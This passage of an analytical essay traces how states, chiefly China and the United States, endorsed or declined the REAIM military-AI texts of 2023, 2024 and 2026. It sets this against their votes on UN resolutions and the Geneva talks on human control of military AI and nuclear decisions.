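Hardly any armed force would want such a weapon, and one with an off switch added would no longer meet the definition. For other autonomous weapons, countries "should decide on their own specific measures".

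This brings Beijing closer to Washington than Tan's speech suggested. Both wanted humans to remain answerable for military AI and wanted to decide for themselves how to regulate most of it. They differed over law: China was open to a treaty banning its narrow category of weapons, modeled on the blinding-laser protocol, while the United States opposed a binding agreement. They differed more seriously over whether a country could responsibly use AI to gain a decisive military lead. The Call's wording let both governments endorse it without settling either dispute.

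In 2023 it was unclear whether even this limited agreement would last. Vestner and François-Blouin already wondered whether China would stay with the process or look for another way to regulate military AI. China's choices at the next two summits would be better evidence of this than its endorsement in The Hague.

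## What the lists of 2024 and 2026 show

China and the United States both endorsed the 2023 Call to Action. China endorsed neither of the texts from the next two summits, while the United States endorsed the one from Seoul in 2024 but not the one from A Coruña in 2026.

| Summit | States attending | Endorsers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | 80 | 57 | Yes | Yes |
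| Seoul, September 2024 | About 90 | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 85 | 35 at the close, 45 by July | No | No |

Attendance stayed roughly level, but the share of attending states that endorsed fell from about 70% in The Hague to about 40% on the closing day in A Coruña. Procedure may explain some of the fall. By Boulanin's account, the Dutch organisers listed every state that did not opt out. Spain's list gained ten names in the five months after its summit, which looks more like governments opting in one at a time. A small foreign ministry that was listed by default in 2023 might never have made a decision in 2026. This does not explain the United States and China well, because their diplomats follow these talks closely.

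### Seoul and the nuclear sentence

South Korea hosted the second summit on 9 and 10 September 2024, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and Britain as co-hosts. Russia was again not invited, according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*. *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out* (Lee, Reuters) reported that about 60 states had endorsed the Blueprint for Action, while roughly 30 others, including China, had sent a government representative but not endorsed it. Officials in Seoul put the number of endorsers at 61, according to Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). The endorsers included Ukraine and Pakistan, neither of which is on the 2023 list.

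The Blueprint, published as REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), has 20 points and is more specific than the Call. AI-enabled weapons, which the Call never mentioned, come first in the Blueprint's list of uses that deserve attention, ahead of AI in cyber operations and systems that advise commanders in combat. The Blueprint asks for "appropriate human involvement", including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force. It also mentions the danger that terrorists or states could use AI to help spread weapons of mass destruction.

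Point 5 of the Blueprint, which drew the most attention, says it is "especially crucial" to keep human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons. The wording closely follows the guideline that the United States had removed from its Political Declaration the year before. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) overstates the Blueprint by calling it an agreement "promising to keep nuclear weapons solely in human control". The endorsers invite governments, companies and others to "stress" and "emphasize" various points, including the one on nuclear weapons.

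China took part in the ministerial dialogue on the closing day but did not endorse. Mao Ning, a spokesperson for its foreign ministry, told reporters afterwards that the delegation had explained China's principles for governing AI and that China remained open to working with others. Mao did not say why China had not endorsed.

The explanations in the press for China's absence therefore come from others, not from China. GZERO Media linked the absence to the sentence on nuclear weapons. The White House had already disclosed that China would not commit to keeping decisions about nuclear weapons under human control, and Tarun Chhabra of the US National Security Council had said that summer that every country should. Experts who spoke to GZERO Media thought China had signalled at the UN that powerful weapons should stay under human control, but had avoided direct official statements about nuclear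 ones.

The nuclear explanation looked weaker two months later, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had therefore accepted the central idea of the Blueprint's nuclear provision, although the Lima wording is narrower. The Blueprint also covers actions that inform such a decision, and a military that wants AI in its early-warning systems might care about the difference.

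Other parts of the Blueprint could also have bothered China. Point 6 calls for "robust control and security measures" to keep military AI away from "irresponsible actors". A government subject to American export controls could easily read that as a defence of them. China's representative complained about such restrictions at a meeting that November, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. Point 19 acknowledges the American Political Declaration by name, and China had never joined it. But no Chinese official is known to have objected to either point.

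Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, took China's absence calmly, telling Lee, "We will never have the whole world on board." Giacomo Persi Paoli of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) called the Blueprint an incremental step, and warned that many countries might stop taking part if the process went too fast.

### A Coruña without either power

Spain hosted the third summit in A Coruña in February 2026. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026), a Reuters report, says that 35 of the 85 states attending had endorsed the Pathways to Action by the end of the summit. It also implies that China endorsed neither of the earlier texts, but China did endorse the 2023 Call to Action.

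Several delegates and other attendees told Reuters that some countries were hesitant to sign joint texts because of friction between the United States and its European allies and uncertainty about what those relations would look like in a few months or years. Brekelmans described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want sensible restrictions but do not want to limit themselves when their adversaries might not. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, told Waldersee that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text.

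Those explanations came from people at the summit who did not speak for the US or Chinese government. Neither government appears to have explained its decision publicly.

Afina's point fits the Pathways document well. The Pathways document invites states to train operators before they use a system, test it against defined uses, review new weapons for legality, and keep audit trails with a way to report incidents. It encourages each government to appoint a national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer. States would also voluntarily share information about their oversight arrangements, explore visits to each other's facilities, and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis.

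This explains the American decision less convincingly. The United States' own Political Declaration already covered testing, training, legal reviews and auditable documentation. The voluntary visits and exchanges go further, but a government could endorse the text without taking part in them. The change of administration was a larger difference.

The closest thing to an official American reason for not endorsing the Pathways comes from a UN vote three months earlier. In its *Explanation of vote* on a resolution about military AI, the US delegation rejected "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI", saying these would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. But it also welcomed "engagement with nations on this topic outside the UN". Taken literally, that left room to endorse the Pathways, since REAIM is outside the UN. The United States may have declined because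 the Pathways takes note of the resolution it had just opposed. It is at least as likely that the administration did not want to join another multilateral text on AI in any forum.

The Pathways does not mention nuclear weapons, name the Political Declaration, or include anything like the Blueprint's point about irresponsible actors. If one of these had been China's only obstacle in Seoul, China should have found the 2026 text easier to accept. It may instead have disliked the new proposals on transparency, or had doubts about the summits themselves, which would fit Tan Jian's argument in The Hague that the UN should be the main channel.

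### Who left and who joined

Spain kept its list open after the summit. The version the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs had online on 5 July 2026 has 45 names, 33 of which are also on the Dutch list from 2023.

| Comparison | Number | States |
|---|---|---|
| On both lists | 33 | Armenia, Australia, Belgium, Bulgaria, Canada, Chile, Croatia, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Ecuador, Finland, France, Georgia, Germany, Greece, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, Malta, Morocco, Netherlands, Norway, Portugal, Romania, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Turkey, United Kingdom |
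| Only on the 2023 list | 24 | Azerbaijan, China, El Salvador, Estonia, Iraq, Jordan, Kuwait, Latvia, Lithuania, Malaysia, Moldova, Mongolia, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Palestine, Poland, Qatar, Rwanda, Serbia, Slovakia, Tunisia, United States, Yemen, Zimbabwe |
| Only on the 2026 list | 12 | Albania, Austria, Ghana, Hungary, Iceland, Ireland, Kenya, Pakistan, Panama, Philippines, Senegal, Ukraine |

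EU or NATO members make up 28 of the 45 names on the newer list, or 62%, up from 54% in 2023. All six Middle Eastern endorsers are gone. The number of African endorsers held roughly steady. Morocco stayed and Ghana, Kenya and Senegal joined, while Rwanda, Tunisia and Zimbabwe are no longer on the list. Ukraine endorsed while still at war. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only Britain and France remain. With the addition of Pakistan, three of the nine nuclear-armed states are on the list, down from four in 2023.

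The absence of Poland and the three Baltic states is hard to explain. All four border Russia or its ally Belarus, and all four announced in 2025 that they were leaving the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, so they may have become wary of any text about restraint. However, Finland also left the mine treaty and has a much longer border with Russia, and it is on the list. The four may also have been reluctant to endorse a text that the United States, their most important ally, had declined, given the tensions that delegates described to Reuters. Romania also relies on American protection, but it endorsed the text. No official statement supports either explanation, and some of the four could still join if Spain keeps the list open.

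The 24 states did not withdraw their endorsement of the Call by staying off the later list, because the Call, the Blueprint and the Pathways are separate documents with separate lists. The Pathways builds on the two earlier texts without replacing them, and asks governments to tell their defence industries about all three. A state that wanted to withdraw its endorsement of the Call would presumably have to ask the Dutch government, which published the list, to remove its name, and none is known to have done so.

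Staying off the later lists also did not break a promise. The Call's one commitment was to continue a global dialogue, and China did that by going to Seoul. The later lists show that the United States and China did not want to endorse more than they already had, which is weaker evidence that they no longer supported the Call than a withdrawal would have been.

### The votes at the United Nations

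The Netherlands and South Korea also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where every member has a vote. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page from the UN disarmament office (UNODA), describes their December 2024 resolution as the Assembly's first on military AI. The Dutch government traces the resolution directly to the Call in *United Nations adopts Dutch AI resolution*. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, mainly on uses other than autonomous weapons.

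Austria, Brazil and the Philippines had not endorsed the Call, but they were among the sponsors named on the United Nations draft of October 2024, as was the United States. Brazil is still missing from the 2026 list. Its sponsorship of the 2024 draft shows that it was willing to work with the summit's hosts on military AI, so its objection in 2023 was probably not to discussing the subject.

In the General Assembly's disarmament committee, 165 states voted for the 2024 draft, two voted against and six abstained, according to the United Nations. A year later the hosts proposed a successor resolution, which set up a three-day meeting in Geneva. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to five, with five abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

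| State | 2024 resolution | 2025 resolution |
|---|---|---|
| United States | For | Against |
| China | Almost certainly for | Almost certainly for |
| Russia | Against | Against |
| Israel | For | Against |
| India | Probably for | For |

The UN's summaries name only the states that opposed or abstained, and China is not among them in either year. China's representative spoke at the 2024 meeting, and China voted on other resolutions on the day of the 2025 vote, so it probably did not miss either vote.

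China stopped endorsing the REAIM summit documents in 2024 and the United States stopped in 2026, but their UN votes follow a different pattern. China seems to have supported the hosts both times, while the United States changed sides and voted with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, saw the American reversal as consistent with President Donald Trump's aim of winning a "race" for global dominance in AI. China's votes strengthen the case that it objects more to the summits than to their subject, though a resolution that mostly arranges reports and meetings is easy to support.

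India voted for the 2025 resolution but abstained on two of its paragraphs. In its explanation, India (2025) wrote that humanitarian law governs armed conflict and that India does not accept obligations from human rights law there, including for military AI. The Blueprint and the Pathways both refer to human rights law. India's objection is a more concrete reason for it to stay off the newer list than its general preference for UN forums, although India raised the objection about the resolution rather than those documents.

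On the same day, the Assembly voted on a separate resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that include AI. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, although all three had endorsed the nuclear sentence in Seoul. Russia and Israel were also among the nine states that opposed it. China did not vote against it, although it had not endorsed the Seoul sentence. Evidently, a government's position on one text does not reliably indicate its position on the principle.

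### The Geneva talks of 2026

The meeting set up by the 2025 resolution took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Small Wars Journal (2026) pointed out that 167 countries had backed this meeting, whereas individual states or organisations had started all earlier discussions of military AI governance, outside a formal UN process.

The United States did not attend the talks. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that participants considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to voluntary exchanges of information. Russia firmly opposed anything binding. The participants reached no consensus on measures, though most agreed that more talks would be useful. The South Korean ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that states prepare follow-up steps for the General Assembly that autumn.

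The United States' absence from the Geneva meeting is arguably a bigger departure from the Call than its missing endorsement in A Coruña, since the Geneva meeting was little more than a dialogue. The United States could reply that the Call did not specify a UN dialogue.

The Geneva Centre for Security Policy thinks these meetings could grow into a single permanent forum for military AI, but its *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) names two obstacles, the patchwork of existing initiatives and the great powers' reluctance to develop norms together. The separate talks on autonomous weapons met similar reluctance. In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text defining these weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Two months later, another round ended with only an agreement to keep talking. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more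 talks* (2026) attributed the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

### Cooperation that the lists miss

China and the United States moved closer on nuclear decisions in their Lima statement of November 2024. The statement came out of a meeting between their presidents, so it appears on no summit list. Someone who looked only at the lists would conclude that China had moved away from the United States on military AI that autumn.

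A further sign of direct contact came in September 2026, with a proposal for the United States and China to set up an alert system for AI safety problems that could threaten national security. Robin Geiss, the head of UNIDIR, cited it in October as evidence that worry about AI was crossing geopolitical blocs, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). It was only a proposal, and it concerned AI safety in general more than the conduct of armed forces.

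Geiss also said that UNIDIR's new centre on AI, peace and security had received money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. No REAIM list has included all five. Funding a research centre commits a government to very little, and Geiss was vague about what its new forum on military AI would do.
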